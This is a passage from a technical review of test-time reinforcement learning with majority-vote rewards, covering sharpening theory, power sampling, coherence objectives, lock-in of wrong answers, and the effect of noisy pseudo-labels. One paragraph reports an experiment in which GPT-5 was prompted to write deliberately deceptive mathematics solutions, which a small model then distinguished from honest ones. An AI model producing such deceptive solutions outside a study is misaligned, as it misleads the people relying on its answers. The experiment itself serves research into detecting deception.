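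AlphaZero shows that a program can learn through computation, but its reward was more reliable than TTRL's. As Zenil and colleagues emphasise, the rules and the winning condition stayed fixed however the program played, so every finished game had a correct score. TTRL relies on a majority vote, which can be wrong. The possibility of learning through computation does not show that a vote, or any other reward a model generates for itself, would guide that learning well.

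### Sharpening towards the most likely response

A self-training loop needs some way to prefer certain outputs over others. Zenil and colleagues show why plain imitation is not enough. If a new model R learns to predict samples from an old model Q, its expected loss is

H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ R)

where the KL divergence measures how far R is from Q and is zero only when the two are equal. The best possible student is therefore an exact copy.

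Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, study one of the simplest signals a model could use to rank its own responses, the log-probability it gives to each complete response. They accept that self-training creates no information and describe the gain as computational. Scoring a finished response takes little computation, because it only requires adding the log-probabilities of its tokens. Finding the response with the highest score is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no efficient general method is known. A model can therefore give its highest score to a response that it rarely samples, which is an example of the wider gap in difficulty between generating and verifying.

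Generation can miss a model's most probable response, as an example adapted from Karan and Du shows. Suppose a model begins a solution with "Factor" 40% of the time and "Expand" 60% of the time. "Factor" always leads to the same continuation, while "Expand" leads to three different ones equally often. The complete "Factor" solution then has a probability of 40%, and each "Expand" solution has a probability of 20%. Greedy decoding picks "Expand" because it is the more probable first word, and so produces a solution half as likely as the "Factor" one.

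Huang and colleagues write y*(x) for the base model's most likely response to prompt x. They call a trained model (ε, δ)-*sharpened* if it gives y*(x) a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a share ε of prompts. A δ below one half is enough for practical purposes, because greedy decoding always finds a response that has more than half the probability. Each token in such a response must also have a probability above one half, given the tokens before it.

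The cost of sharpening depends on how often the base model already produces that response. Huang and colleagues measure this with the *coverage coefficient*:

C_cov = average over prompts of 1 / π_base(y*(x) | x)

For each prompt, the fraction is the average number of samples needed to see y* once. If the probability of y* is 0.5 on half the prompts and 0.001 on the other half, the coefficient is 501, and the hard prompts contribute 500 of that.

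Their simplest algorithm draws N responses to each of n prompts, keeps the most probable response to each and fine-tunes the model on the ones it kept. No more than a share C_cov / N of prompts can need over N samples on average, so keeping failures below ε takes roughly C_cov / ε samples per prompt. The fine-tuned model must then generalise from n prompts to the rest, and for a fixed δ this takes about log|Π| / ε prompts, where |Π| is the number of models that training could choose from. The total is therefore of the order of

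C_cov · log|Π| / ε²

Huang and colleagues also prove that, for some families of models, any method that can only sample responses and read their probabilities needs nearly this many samples. Fine-tuning on the best of N is therefore optimal in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors and the dependence on δ. Varying the number of samples from prompt to prompt avoids this lower bound and reduces 1/ε² to 1/ε. The upper bound assumes that the model being trained can represent the best-of-N distribution, which is not guaranteed.

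Reinforcement learning can avoid the dependence on coverage, but only if it explores. Huang and colleagues analyse an algorithm called XPO, which updates the model as it samples and adds a bonus for trying unfamiliar responses. The amount of sampling it needs depends on how well the scores of some responses predict the scores of others. In a simple class of models whose scores are linear in d known features, this amount grows polynomially with d, while C_cov can grow exponentially. The algorithm can use each score to learn about the shared parameters, and so work out which response is most probable without having to draw it by chance.

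This is the closest sharpening theory comes to showing that a model can exceed its prior, because exploration can find a response that the base model would almost never have sampled. But the guarantee does not apply to TTRL, because language models are not linear in known features and TTRL's version of GRPO has no exploration bonus. The target is also still the response that the base model rates highest, and the theorems do not guarantee that this response is correct.

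Huang and colleagues tested whether a model's most probable response tends to be correct. They sampled up to 50 responses per prompt from several models on mathematics, logic and science tasks and kept the most probable one. This beat ordinary sampling at temperature 1 for every combination of model and task, but did not always beat greedy decoding. Most of the gain came within the first 10 to 20 samples. Correct responses tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones, but selecting by probability also favoured short responses, which sometimes left out useful reasoning. GPT-3.5 got worse on GSM8K for this reason. Choosing by majority vote or by average log-probability per token generally worked better.

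They then built the selection into the weights by fine-tuning. Compared with the original model's greedy accuracy, Phi-3.5-Mini improved in relative terms by 19% on the MATH competition problems, 12% on a logic test, and less than 2% on GSM8K. Mistral-7B improved by about 9% on MATH, with a standard error or spread of more than 5 points across three runs. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they probably overstate the gains somewhat.

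### Sharpening without training

If a gain comes from sharpening, better sampling should produce it without changing the weights. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this by sampling from the *power distribution*, which raises the probability of each complete response to a power α and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the sharpening theory, when reinforcement learning rewards each response with its log-probability under the base model and includes a KL penalty of strength β, the exact solution is the base model's power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β.

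The power distribution is different from low-temperature sampling, which sharpens one token at a time. In the "Factor" example, the two methods move the best solution in opposite directions:

| Solution | Base model | Temperature 0.5 | Power distribution, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Factor" | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Each of the three "Expand" solutions | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

Low temperature squares the probabilities of the first words, 0.4 and 0.6, and so favours "Expand" even more. The power distribution squares the probabilities of complete solutions and so favours the most likely complete solution. Karan and Du suggest that this helps with reasoning because an early step can be likely even though each path from it is unlikely.

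Rescaling exactly would require the probabilities of all possible responses, so they use Metropolis-Hastings, a standard method for sampling from a distribution known only up to a constant. Their sampler writes the response in blocks. After each block, it repeatedly picks a random earlier position, rewrites the text from there and decides whether to keep the new version. If the base model does the rewriting, the probability of acceptance is

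min(1, (new probability / old probability)^(α − 1))

With α = 2, the sampler always accepts a more probable version and accepts one that is half as probable half the time.

Karan and Du compared the method with GRPO on three small models. Sampling came close to GRPO on MATH-500, which has the kind of problems GRPO was trained on, and could beat it on the programming test HumanEval and on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests open-ended answers. Its outputs were also more varied, and its pass@k was much better. Sampling did not change the weights, so none of these gains can have come from new knowledge. The results do not prove that GRPO works the same way, because two methods can reach similar scores by solving different problems.

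The original sampler is slow because it regenerates much of the text many times. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) adjusts the token probabilities during ordinary generation and reports more than ten times lower latency. *Power-SMC* (2026) develops several candidates in parallel and weights them by how well they fit the power distribution. It matched or exceeded Metropolis-Hastings in accuracy on four benchmarks and ran up to 17.6 times as fast. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) concentrates the rewriting on the few places where the model is uncertain, which tend to be close together.

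Training can also replace most of the extra sampling. In *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), using sixteen candidates improved the untrained model by 12.4 points. Training the model towards the power distribution improved it by 11.6 points with a single generation, and running the sampler on the trained model added only another 1.6. We would expect this if training mostly stored the results of a search the base model could already carry out.

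The power distribution itself may not be the right target. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) fine-tuned models to match this distribution much more closely than the samplers do. The gains were noisy and appeared only for certain models and tasks. The researchers conclude that the samplers work by finding responses that have high probability under the base model, whether or not the samplers reproduce the power distribution exactly. Their findings do not weaken the basic case for sharpening.

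### Answers that predict one another

Sharpening theory scores the responses to each question separately, so it leaves out the feedback between questions that, according to Zuo and colleagues, let the model beat the initial vote. Two theories of *coherence* describe how agreement across questions could serve as a training signal.

The simpler approach compares a model's answers to different wordings of the same question. In *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025) replace a model with the nearest one that answers every wording identically. They prove that the replacement is closer to the ideal model, provided that the ideal model also answers every wording identically. If closeness is measured by squared distance, the improvement is at least the squared distance between the original model and its replacement, by the same geometry as Pythagoras's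 theorem.

Moving a model's probabilities closer to the truth doesn't necessarily make its answers more accurate. Suppose a yes-or-no question has two wordings, and the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 for one and 0.1 for the other. The nearest consistent model gives it 0.35 for both. The total squared error falls from 0.97 to 0.845, as the theorem guarantees, but the model's preferred answer is now wrong for both wordings instead of one. The method also depends on knowing which questions mean the same thing, which may come from outside the model.

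Qiu and colleagues extend coherence to questions that are merely related. They consider a complete set of answers, one per question, and ask how predictable the set is as a whole. Its coherence is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answers, each conditioned on the questions and answers before it:

coherence = Σ_n log2 p(answer n | question n, all earlier questions and answers)

In the paper's example, a model predicts which sauce a person uses on burgers and on fries. Mayonnaise on both has a probability of 0.30, and four combinations without mayonnaise have a probability of 0.175 each. Mayonnaise is the most likely pair, but it is less likely than mustard on burgers and less likely than ketchup on fries, at 0.30 against 0.35 each time. Coherence can therefore overturn the most likely answer to an individual question, which might be how a model corrects a wrong majority such as the one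 on problem B.

Searching every combination of answers is feasible only for very small sets of questions, so Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly picks one question and draws a new answer to it given the current answers to all the others. They show that a debate between two copies of a model follows the same procedure, with the case for a claim and the case against it as the only two "questions". Debate therefore tends towards arguments that predict each other well, but this does not show that the true side wins.

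Internal coherence maximization (ICM), which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025, has a closely related objective. It searches for a set of labels in which each label is predictable from all the others, not just from the earlier ones. It is practical mainly for tasks with a few possible answers, such as multiple-choice questions. Qiu and colleagues note that fine-tuning on labels found by ICM has matched fine-tuning on true labels. Their explanation is that pretraining has already supplied the supervision. If a model has learned the regularities behind the correct answers, the correct labels will form a more predictable set than a mixture of right and wrong ones. By the same reasoning, ICM should fail when a consistent mistake is just as predictable as the truth.

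The main theorem gives a lower limit on accuracy for a learner that has N labelled examples and prefers sets of answers that are probable under a prior P. With probability 1 − δ, and leaving out a vanishing term,

accuracy ≥ E_Q[accuracy] − √(2L / N) + √(2 / (N·L)) · (H(Q) − KL(Q ‖ P))

where L = log2(1/δ) and Q is any distribution over complete sets of answers. Only the KL term depends on the prior. If Q is the distribution that generates the true answers, the guarantee is therefore strongest for the prior closest to it. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model is the best approximation available.

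The theorem offers little support for training without labels, because its lower limit rises above zero only when N, the number of labelled examples, is greater than roughly 2L. The theorem also assumes that L is much larger than the number of bits needed to describe the answers under the prior. For answers that take 1,000 bits to describe, a useful guarantee would need many thousands of labels. Qiu and colleagues caution that having the best lower limit does not make a method the best in practice, and they did not compare theirs with other forms of regularization. A separate conjecture, supported only by a heuristic argument, is that coherence alone can replace the labelled examples because the pretrained model already reflects them. The definition of coherence also requires that question order makes no difference, which is only approximately true of language models.

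Experiments by Qiu and colleagues give more direct support. In one, GPT-5 wrote honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems, and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B scored them. The deceptive solutions received higher probabilities when judged one at a time, but the honest ones scored higher when the researchers measured how much the solutions in a group helped to predict one another. Comparing solutions across problems thus helped to identify the honest ones, which the small model could not do from a single solution.

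Another experiment ran Gibbs sampling with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on sets of 100 GSM8K questions, using earlier answers as examples in the prompt and leaving the weights unchanged. Over 40 rounds, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. Individual runs peaked at 45.9% on average, but identifying the peak requires the correct answers. Accuracy also rose from roughly 30% to 40% on 200 questions outside the search. Early versions sometimes settled on a narrow set of coherent but poor answers, so the researchers had to draw half of the new answers using the original prompt to keep the process stable. Meta reports 44.4% for the same model on GSM8K with different prompting, which suggests that the search mostly recovered ability the model already had.

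## What majority-vote training does to each problem

Coherence methods compare a model's answers across questions, whereas the TTRL reward for each question depends only on the attempts at that question. We can therefore calculate how the reward changes the model's answers to each question separately, then add the effect of the weights that all the questions share.

### How the majority answer takes over

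He and colleagues start from the usual objective for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which is the expected reward minus β times the divergence from a reference model. For fixed rewards, the best possible model multiplies the reference probability of each attempt by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A majority-vote reward is either 1 or 0, so the factor is e^(1/β) for attempts that end in the majority answer and 1 for all the others. If the majority answer has a total probability of p before the round, its new probability is

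p_new = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the probability of the answer divided by the probability of everything else:

p_new / (1 − p_new) = e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

A real gradient update covers only part of the distance to this solution, so one round multiplies the majority answer's odds by at most e^(1/β), or about 2.72 when β = 1. A majority answer that starts at 0.40, like the one on problem A, would rise to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93 over three full rounds. If each round covered only half the distance, the figures would be 0.52, 0.64 and 0.73.

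The calculation uses the current model as the reference in each round. If the reference were fixed at the base model, with β = 1, the probability would stop at 0.64. By default, He and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, so β mainly describes step size and does not correspond to a setting in their runs.

They prove that p converges to 1 under two assumptions. The first is that the vote picks the same answer in every round, and the second is that every round makes progress. The theorem as stated asks only that p keeps rising, but a rising quantity can level off below 1. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger condition, that each round covers at least a fixed fraction s of the distance to the optimum. The convergence is then geometric. Once p is close to 1, each round multiplies the remaining probability, 1 − p, by roughly

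1 − s · (1 − e^(−1/β))

or less. With β = 1 and full steps, this is about 0.37, so each round removes nearly two thirds of what is left.

In the limit, the model gives only the majority answer, but the attempts that lead to it keep the relative probabilities they had in the base model. If a sound derivation was twice as likely as a lucky guess that reached the same answer, it remains twice as likely. This is equivalent to sampling from the base model and discarding every attempt that ends in a different answer. It differs from the sharpening that Huang and colleagues analysed, which concentrates probability on a single response.

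To check the theorem, He and colleagues trained a model on each of four MATH-500 problems separately, with 1,024 attempts per vote. The leading answer to each problem started with 7% to 15% of the attempts. Its share rose at each of the first ten steps and reached at least 98.5% by step 50, and the leading answer stayed the same on all four problems. But a vote over 1,024 attempts is much steadier than one over the 8 used in the group's main experiments or the 64 used in TTRL.

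The first assumption often fails in an ordinary TTRL run. Zuo et al. measured a rise in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500. For accuracy to rise that much, the majority answer must have changed on at least 90 or so of the 500 problems. He et al. argue that the majority is stable because the leading answer keeps gaining probability, but they assume that the vote keeps selecting that answer, and they leave out updates from other questions. The theorem therefore describes a question whose vote has already settled, and cannot be used to predict which answer a vote will settle on.

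### The three-problem test after full sharpening

In the three-problem test, the same training update can raise one score and lower another. The table assumes β = 1, full steps, a stable majority and separate weights for each problem.

| Round | Correct answer on A | Correct answer on B | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.256 | 0.552 |
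| 2 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.298 | 0.467 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.319 | 0.397 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Problem C stays at zero. Pass@1 rises from 0.20 to 1/3 because A gains 0.60 while B loses 0.20. Pass@8 falls from about 0.605 to 1/3 because eight attempts at B included the correct answer 83% of the time before training and never do after it. The majority-vote score is 1/3 both before and after training.

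So if each problem's majority answer stays the same during training, training helps only if the base model's majority vote scores higher than its single attempts. On a benchmark made up entirely of problems like B, training would lower pass@1 from 0.20 to zero.

Another experiment by He and colleagues tested how often training on a single problem changes whether the model gets it right. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 random MATH-500 problems, for 100 passes with eight attempts per pass. The reward was each attempt's average log-probability per token, a measure of the model's confidence, rather than agreement with the majority. By their calculation, this reward also sharpens the model's distribution, because one full round raises the probability of each attempt to the power 1 + 1/(β · length) before rescaling. The result is a length-adjusted form of the power distribution.

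The greedy answer changed between right and wrong in only 3 of the 25 runs, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. In the other 22, training raised the model's confidence in its existing answer. In the two runs that improved, the highest-reward attempt was usually correct even while the greedy answer was still wrong. A correct solution already scored highly under the model, but greedy decoding missed it, as it misses "Factor" in the earlier example. In the run that went from right to wrong, the highest-reward attempt alternated between right and wrong.

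The experiment supports the view that training on one problem mostly amplifies the model's existing preference. That preference changed in 3 of 25 runs of one small model, so the true rate of such changes could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

### Two reasons why a vote is wrong

Several of Wang and colleagues' 30 TTRL runs failed. They separate two sources of error in a majority vote. One is *population-majority bias*, in which the model's most probable answer is wrong and would win even with unlimited votes. The other is sampling variation, in which the attempts drawn at one step happen to give a different majority from unlimited sampling.

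They work this out for questions with two possible answers and a model that does not change during the vote. Let ρ be the probability that a single attempt is correct, m the number of votes, and V the probability that the sampled majority differs from the model's most probable answer. Then

V ≤ exp(−2m · (ρ − 1/2)²)

which shrinks exponentially as m grows. If ρ is above one half, the pseudo-label is wrong with probability V, so more votes make it more reliable. If ρ is below one half, the pseudo-label is wrong with probability 1 − V, and more votes make the error more certain.

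*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Li and Long, 2026) shows that questions with more than two answers follow the same pattern. On problem B, for example, the correct answer wins a vote among 8 attempts a little over 25% of the time, but wins a vote among 64 only about 5% of the time.

It isn't possible to tell from the model's own samples which case applies. When Wang and colleagues drew 32 attempts at each AMC problem from a small Qwen model, the attempts agreed almost completely on some problems and gave many competing answers on others. If nearly all the attempts agree, resampling would probably give the same majority, but that majority may still be wrong. Wang and colleagues conclude that population-majority bias is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision, and they designed their training method to limit only the damage from sampling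 variation. Their bound on the trained model's error includes a separate term for the share of questions on which the most probable answer is wrong, and taking more votes does not reduce that term.

### Which of two close answers wins

Each update moves the model only a little, so the outcome for a question usually depends on the combined effect of many early votes rather than on one unlucky vote. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) calculated how likely each answer is to end up with nearly all the probability, which is called *lock-in*.

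Their starting point is a question on which two answers are close and ahead of the rest. Let g be the logarithm of the leader's probability divided by the runner-up's, η the effective step size of training, and Z a random draw from the standard normal distribution. If each answer had its own adjustable score, then for small steps

probability that the runner-up wins ≈ probability that Z > g / (σ√η)

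The constant σ measures the noise in the votes, which depends on the number of votes and on how much probability the other answers have. The square root arises because the outcome stays open for a number of steps proportional to 1/η, and each step adds a random push proportional to η. The sum of these random pushes is therefore proportional to √η.

Suppose the leader has a probability of 0.42, the runner-up 0.38 and a third answer 0.20. With eight votes per step, σ is about 0.46. The runner-up wins about 25% of the time with η = 0.1, but 1.5% with η = 0.01. On problem A, where the answers start at 0.40 and 0.25, the formula gives the runner-up a chance well below 1% even with the larger step. Sampling noise therefore matters mainly when two answers start almost level, and a correct answer as far behind as the one on problem B is very unlikely to win by luck.

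The outcome depends on the early votes because each win raises the leading answer's probability, making it more likely to win again. This process amplifies a random push at the start, whereas the same push later is too small to reverse the lead. In simulations, the last change of leader usually came long before lock-in. In real training, Hwang and colleagues counted an answer as the winner once its probability reached 0.95. They continued some runs for 300 steps, and no other answer overtook the winner on any of the 1,792 questions decided in those runs.

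If several answers start nearly tied, the winner is the one whose starting score plus independent normal noise is highest. In simulations with three exactly tied answers, each won about a third of the time. The probability that an answer clearly behind the leading group wins goes to zero as the steps get smaller.

### How shared weights change the race

A neural network does not have a separate score for each answer that training can adjust on its own. An update aimed at one answer also changes the others, to an extent that depends on how much their gradients overlap. As two leading answers gain probability, training pushes the trailing answers down, and the leader that overlaps more with them goes down too. Hwang and colleagues call this *spillover*. It adds a shift, B, to the formula:

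probability that the runner-up wins ≈ probability that Z > (g + B) / (σ√η)

In one of the paper's three-answer examples, B is about −0.083. The starting probabilities are again 0.42, 0.38 and 0.20, so the first answer leads by 0.100 in log-odds, and spillover cancels most of that lead. At η = 0.01, spillover raises the runner-up's chance of winning from 1.5% to about 36%. Smaller steps still make the outcome more predictable, but they sometimes favour the runner-up, whereas without spillover they would always favour the answer that starts ahead.

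Hwang and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using 500 ten-option questions from the knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro for each model. They ended the prompt just before the answer letter so they could read the exact probabilities of the ten options. On 113 of the 500 questions for the smaller Qwen model, the most probable option was wrong and the second most probable was right.

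Before training, they measured the gradient overlaps for each question, simulated training 2,000 times per run with those overlaps held constant, and recorded the predictions. They then trained the models and compared the results with the predictions using the Brier score, the mean squared error of a probability forecast. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. On runs whose outcome was uncertain, the simulations scored 0.057 to 0.084 better than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. On the Llama model, the simulations scored 0.139, while a formula without spillover scored 0.269, worse than always forecasting 50%.

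The predictions were recorded first, so this is strong evidence that the starting state largely determines which answer wins. The exact probabilities are less reliable. They were too extreme for the two small models and too cautious for the 7B model. The two-leader formula also fails when a third answer is close. A check before training can flag such questions. On flagged questions where three or more options were close, an option outside the top two won 31% to 61% of the time.

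Training on one question also affects the answers to others. Hwang and colleagues trained 448 sets of 2 to 64 questions on shared weights. In the sets of 64, the initially leading answer won on 68% of questions. The predicted rate was 67%, compared with 83% if the same questions were trained separately. A question's own update supplied 80% of the total push on the gap between its two leading answers when questions were trained in pairs, but only 8% in sets of 64.

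TTRL benchmarks contain 30 to 500 questions. If their questions interact as strongly, training on one question could often change the majority answer to another, which would explain why the stable-majority assumption fails in practice. The new majority answer may be wrong, but He and colleagues found that training on wrong majority answers could still improve accuracy on other problems.

All these experiments used single-token answers, whereas in a typical TTRL run the model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Hwang and colleagues also omitted the KL penalty and the cap on individual updates that standard GRPO includes. They leave free-form answers, long reasoning and larger models as open questions.

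### Counting the problems that improved and got worse

Lin and colleagues followed individual problems through full TTRL runs with written solutions. For each problem, they compared the share of correct attempts at the start of training with the share at the end, averaging over the first three checkpoints and the last five. They used six categories:

| Category | Share correct at the start | Share correct at the end |
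|---|---|---|
| Stable always right | at least 0.7 | at least 0.6 |
| Degraded | at least 0.5 | more than 0.2 below the start |
| Learned | below 0.15 | at least 0.5 |
| Marginal degraded | 0.15 to 0.7 | more than 0.15 below the start |
| Marginal stable | 0.15 to 0.7 | no more than 0.15 below the start |
| Always wrong | below 0.15 | below 0.5 |

Lin and colleagues classed 44.5% of cases across three models on MATH-500 and AIME 2025 as stable (always right), 21.6% as degraded and 0.7% as learned. Degraded cases outnumbered learned ones by 31 to 1. They therefore call TTRL's headline gains "largely an illusion of learning".

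The definitions contribute to that ratio. A problem that starts with half its attempts correct counts as degraded if its accuracy falls by just over 0.2, while a problem counts as learned only if its accuracy rises from below 0.15 to at least 0.5. Problem A, which sharpening takes from 0.40 to 1.00, would be "marginal stable", which Lin and colleagues describe as no significant change. A problem that falls from 1.00 to 0.65 meets the conditions for both "stable always right" and "degraded", although they call the categories mutually exclusive.

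The averages also hide large differences between the models, as the results on MATH-500 show:

| Model | Stable always right | Degraded | Learned | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.8% | 53.8% | 0.2% | 43.9 → 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.0% | 13.8% | 0.6% | 77.2 → 81.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 52.9 → 89.1 |

The overall percentages fit a pool of 1,590 cases, with three models attempting 530 problems each. If that is the pool, the Llama model's results on MATH-500 account for 269 of about 343 degraded cases. Qwen3-4B contributes only four from that benchmark, so the 31-to-1 ratio mostly reflects one weak model. Lin and colleagues found the worst damage where a model was good enough to produce plausible wrong answers but too weak to recover from them. On AIME 2025, the Llama model got almost everything wrong from the start, so its results could hardly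 get worse.

The counts for the weaker models are also hard to reconcile with their test scores. Lin and colleagues report that degraded problems lost 63 percentage points of accuracy on average for the Llama model. Weighting each category's average change by its share of problems gives an overall fall of about 36 points on MATH-500, yet pass@1 on the same benchmark rose by 8 points. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same calculation gives a fall of about 9 points, while pass@1 rose by 4. The weighted average should equal the change in pass@1, so the two measures must come from different attempts, checkpoints or ways of reading answers. Until the discrepancy is explained, the 21.6% figure is weak evidence of how many problems TTRL harms.

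### A large gain with almost no learned problems

The 0.7% figure is also consistent with Qwen3-4B's result on AIME 2024, where TTRL raised pass@1 from 3.3% to 36.7%, equivalent to solving ten more of the 30 problems. The 0.7% excludes AIME 2024, and 94% of the cases behind it come from MATH-500. Even if Lin and colleagues had included AIME 2024 and counted ten learned problems there, the overall figure would have risen only to about 1.3%.

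The few learned cases come disproportionately from the hard benchmark, AIME 2025. Learned cases make up 0.7% of the pool of 1,590, or 11 cases, and six of these are from MATH-500. The other five must be from AIME 2025, where the 7B Qwen model learned none and the Llama model still scored zero after training. Qwen3-4B would therefore have learned all five, or about 17% of the benchmark's 30 problems.

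The classification also depends on how initial accuracy is measured. Lin and colleagues took it from the first three checkpoints of training, by which time a model may already have improved. By this measure, Qwen3-4B started with at least 70% of its attempts correct on 74.4% of MATH-500 problems. Those problems alone would contribute at least 52 percentage points to the benchmark average, but the untrained model scored only 52.9% on the whole benchmark. Both figures can describe the untrained model only if nearly all of those problems were close to the 70% threshold and the model failed almost every attempt at the rest. More likely, much of the gain came before or during the first three checkpoints, and the classification counted it as existing ability.

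The gain may have been this fast because unfinished answers had held down the untrained model's score. The runs cut off responses at 3,072 tokens, and the model could have learned early to finish within that limit. The classification cannot distinguish this from a rapid improvement in reasoning.

### The extinction window

Lin and colleagues also examined when correct answers disappeared. Among the MATH-500 problems that the Llama model ended up getting wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none by the final third. They call the early period, when the correct answer can still win, the *correct-answer extinction window*. It lasted for about the first third of training on MATH-500 and ended sooner on the two AIME benchmarks.

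The window closes because each time a wrong answer wins the vote, training makes correct attempts rarer, so the wrong answer is more likely to win the next vote. Lin and colleagues found that degraded problems rarely recovered, which resembles the lock-in that Hwang and colleagues measured on single-token answers.

Some of the decline is a selection effect, because the analysis covered only problems on which the model finished badly. The timing of the decline is more informative. Lin and colleagues tracked the *flip rate*, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one training step to the next, which can be measured without knowing the true answers. The flip rate usually peaked early and fell as the votes settled, before pass@1 visibly dropped. For the Llama model on MATH-500, the correct answer appeared in 41.1% of attempts while the flip rate was high, but in only 3.3% after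 the flip rate had collapsed.

The flip rate falls as the votes settle, whether they settle on right or wrong answers. It would fall on problem A as the model became reliably correct, and on problem B as the model became reliably wrong. The flip rate can therefore show when there is still time to intervene, which is how Lin and colleagues use it in their proposed remedy, TTRL-Guard, but it cannot identify which problems need intervention.

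## Why wrong majorities can still improve a model

When Zuo and colleagues began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, the majority vote was right on only 37% of the problems, yet training tripled the model's single-attempt accuracy. If the problems were unrelated, training on the other 63% should have been useless or harmful, because a wrong majority could only have made a wrong answer more likely.

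### Lucky hits

Zuo and colleagues' explanation depends on the difference between labels and rewards. *Label accuracy* is the share of questions whose pseudo-label is the true answer. *Reward accuracy* is the share of attempts that receive the same reward as they would have under the true answer. A wrong attempt should earn 0, and it does whenever its answer differs from the pseudo-label, even if the pseudo-label is also wrong (a "lucky hit").

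Suppose a model answers 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6 in five attempts at a question whose true answer is 7. The most common answer, 3, becomes the pseudo-label, so the attempts receive rewards of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. With the true answer as the label, all five rewards would be 0. Label accuracy on this question is therefore zero, but reward accuracy is 60%, because three of the five rewards match.

A wrong pseudo-label gives the wrong reward only to attempts that match it and to attempts that are correct. On such a question,

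reward accuracy = 1 − share of attempts giving the pseudo-label − share giving the true answer

Reward accuracy is therefore high when a model's wrong answers are scattered. On AIME 2024, the untrained model's most frequent answer made up 16.6% of its attempts, and reward accuracy started at 92%. All the wrong rewards were on the 63% of problems with wrong pseudo-labels, so about 13% of the attempts at those problems must have received the wrong reward. During training, label accuracy rarely passed 50%, while reward accuracy stayed above 75%. *TR-ICRL* (2026), a paper on in-context reinforcement learning, reports a similar gap on the same benchmark, with a label accuracy of 16.56% and a reward accuracy of 71.71%.

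### Accurate rewards, useless updates

High reward accuracy does not by itself make an update useful. In the five-attempt example, GRPO gives each of the two 3s an advantage of +1.22 and each of the other attempts −0.82, so it reinforces only wrong attempts. If the true answer were used as the label, the question would produce no update.

On a hard test, almost any rule that rarely gives a reward looks accurate. Before training, the model got 12.9% of its AIME attempts right, so a rule that gave every attempt 0 would have had a reward accuracy of about 87%. The model would have learned nothing from this rule, because equal rewards give advantages of zero.

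When answers are scattered, GRPO also reinforces the few attempts that match a wrong pseudo-label more strongly. If a share p of the attempts give the majority answer, dividing by the standard deviation gives each of those attempts an advantage of √((1 − p) / p). That is 0.33 when p is 90%, but 2.24 when p is 16.6%. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) identifies this normalisation as one way GRPO amplifies a wrong vote. *Hi-TTRL* (2026) therefore tracks a *wrong-promoted rate*, which measures how often the majority reward promotes a wrong attempt. When the pseudo-label is wrong, every promoted attempt is wrong, even if reward accuracy is high.

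Lucky hits thus help to explain why wrong votes do limited damage, but not why the model improves. Reinforcement learning's tolerance of noise is not a sufficient explanation either. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced a random share of true answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. In most of the seven combinations of model and subject, test performance stayed close to that of clean training when up to 30% of labels were wrong, but results varied more at higher rates. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), models trained with 50% noise did clearly worse than models trained on clean data, and none of the improved algorithms tested closed the gap. TTRL began on AIME with an even higher share of wrong labels, 63%.

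These experiments are harsher than TTRL in one respect, because a randomly placed wrong label can fall on a question that the model usually gets right and penalise many correct attempts. In TTRL, the majority vote is wrong only when the correct answer is not the most common one, so there are fewer correct attempts to penalise.

### Errors that cancel across questions

Wilson and colleagues argue that the effect of a wrong label depends on the other questions in the batch. Each question contributes a gradient, a list of adjustments to the model's weights, and GRPO adds these gradients into one update. If wrong labels push the weights in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel, while adjustments that the questions share add up.

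To test this, they sampled 16 attempts per question from five Qwen and Llama models and stored a compressed gradient for each attempt. They could then calculate the update any reward would have produced from the same attempts, so the updates differed only because of the rewards.

They compared updates by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Even two updates made with true answers agree imperfectly if they come from different questions. The researchers therefore split the questions into halves and measured three cosines across them: X between a majority-vote update and a true-answer update, Y between two true-answer updates, and Z between two majority-vote updates. The *corrected cosine*,

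X / √(Y · Z)

estimates how well the majority-vote and true-answer updates would agree with unlimited questions. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, X was 0.834, Y was 0.842 and Z was 0.831, which gives 0.997. Across the five models, the estimates ran from 0.997 to 1.013, and every 95% interval included 1. Sampling error can push an estimate above 1. The intervals for the two Llama models were wide enough to allow a true value as low as about 0.92.

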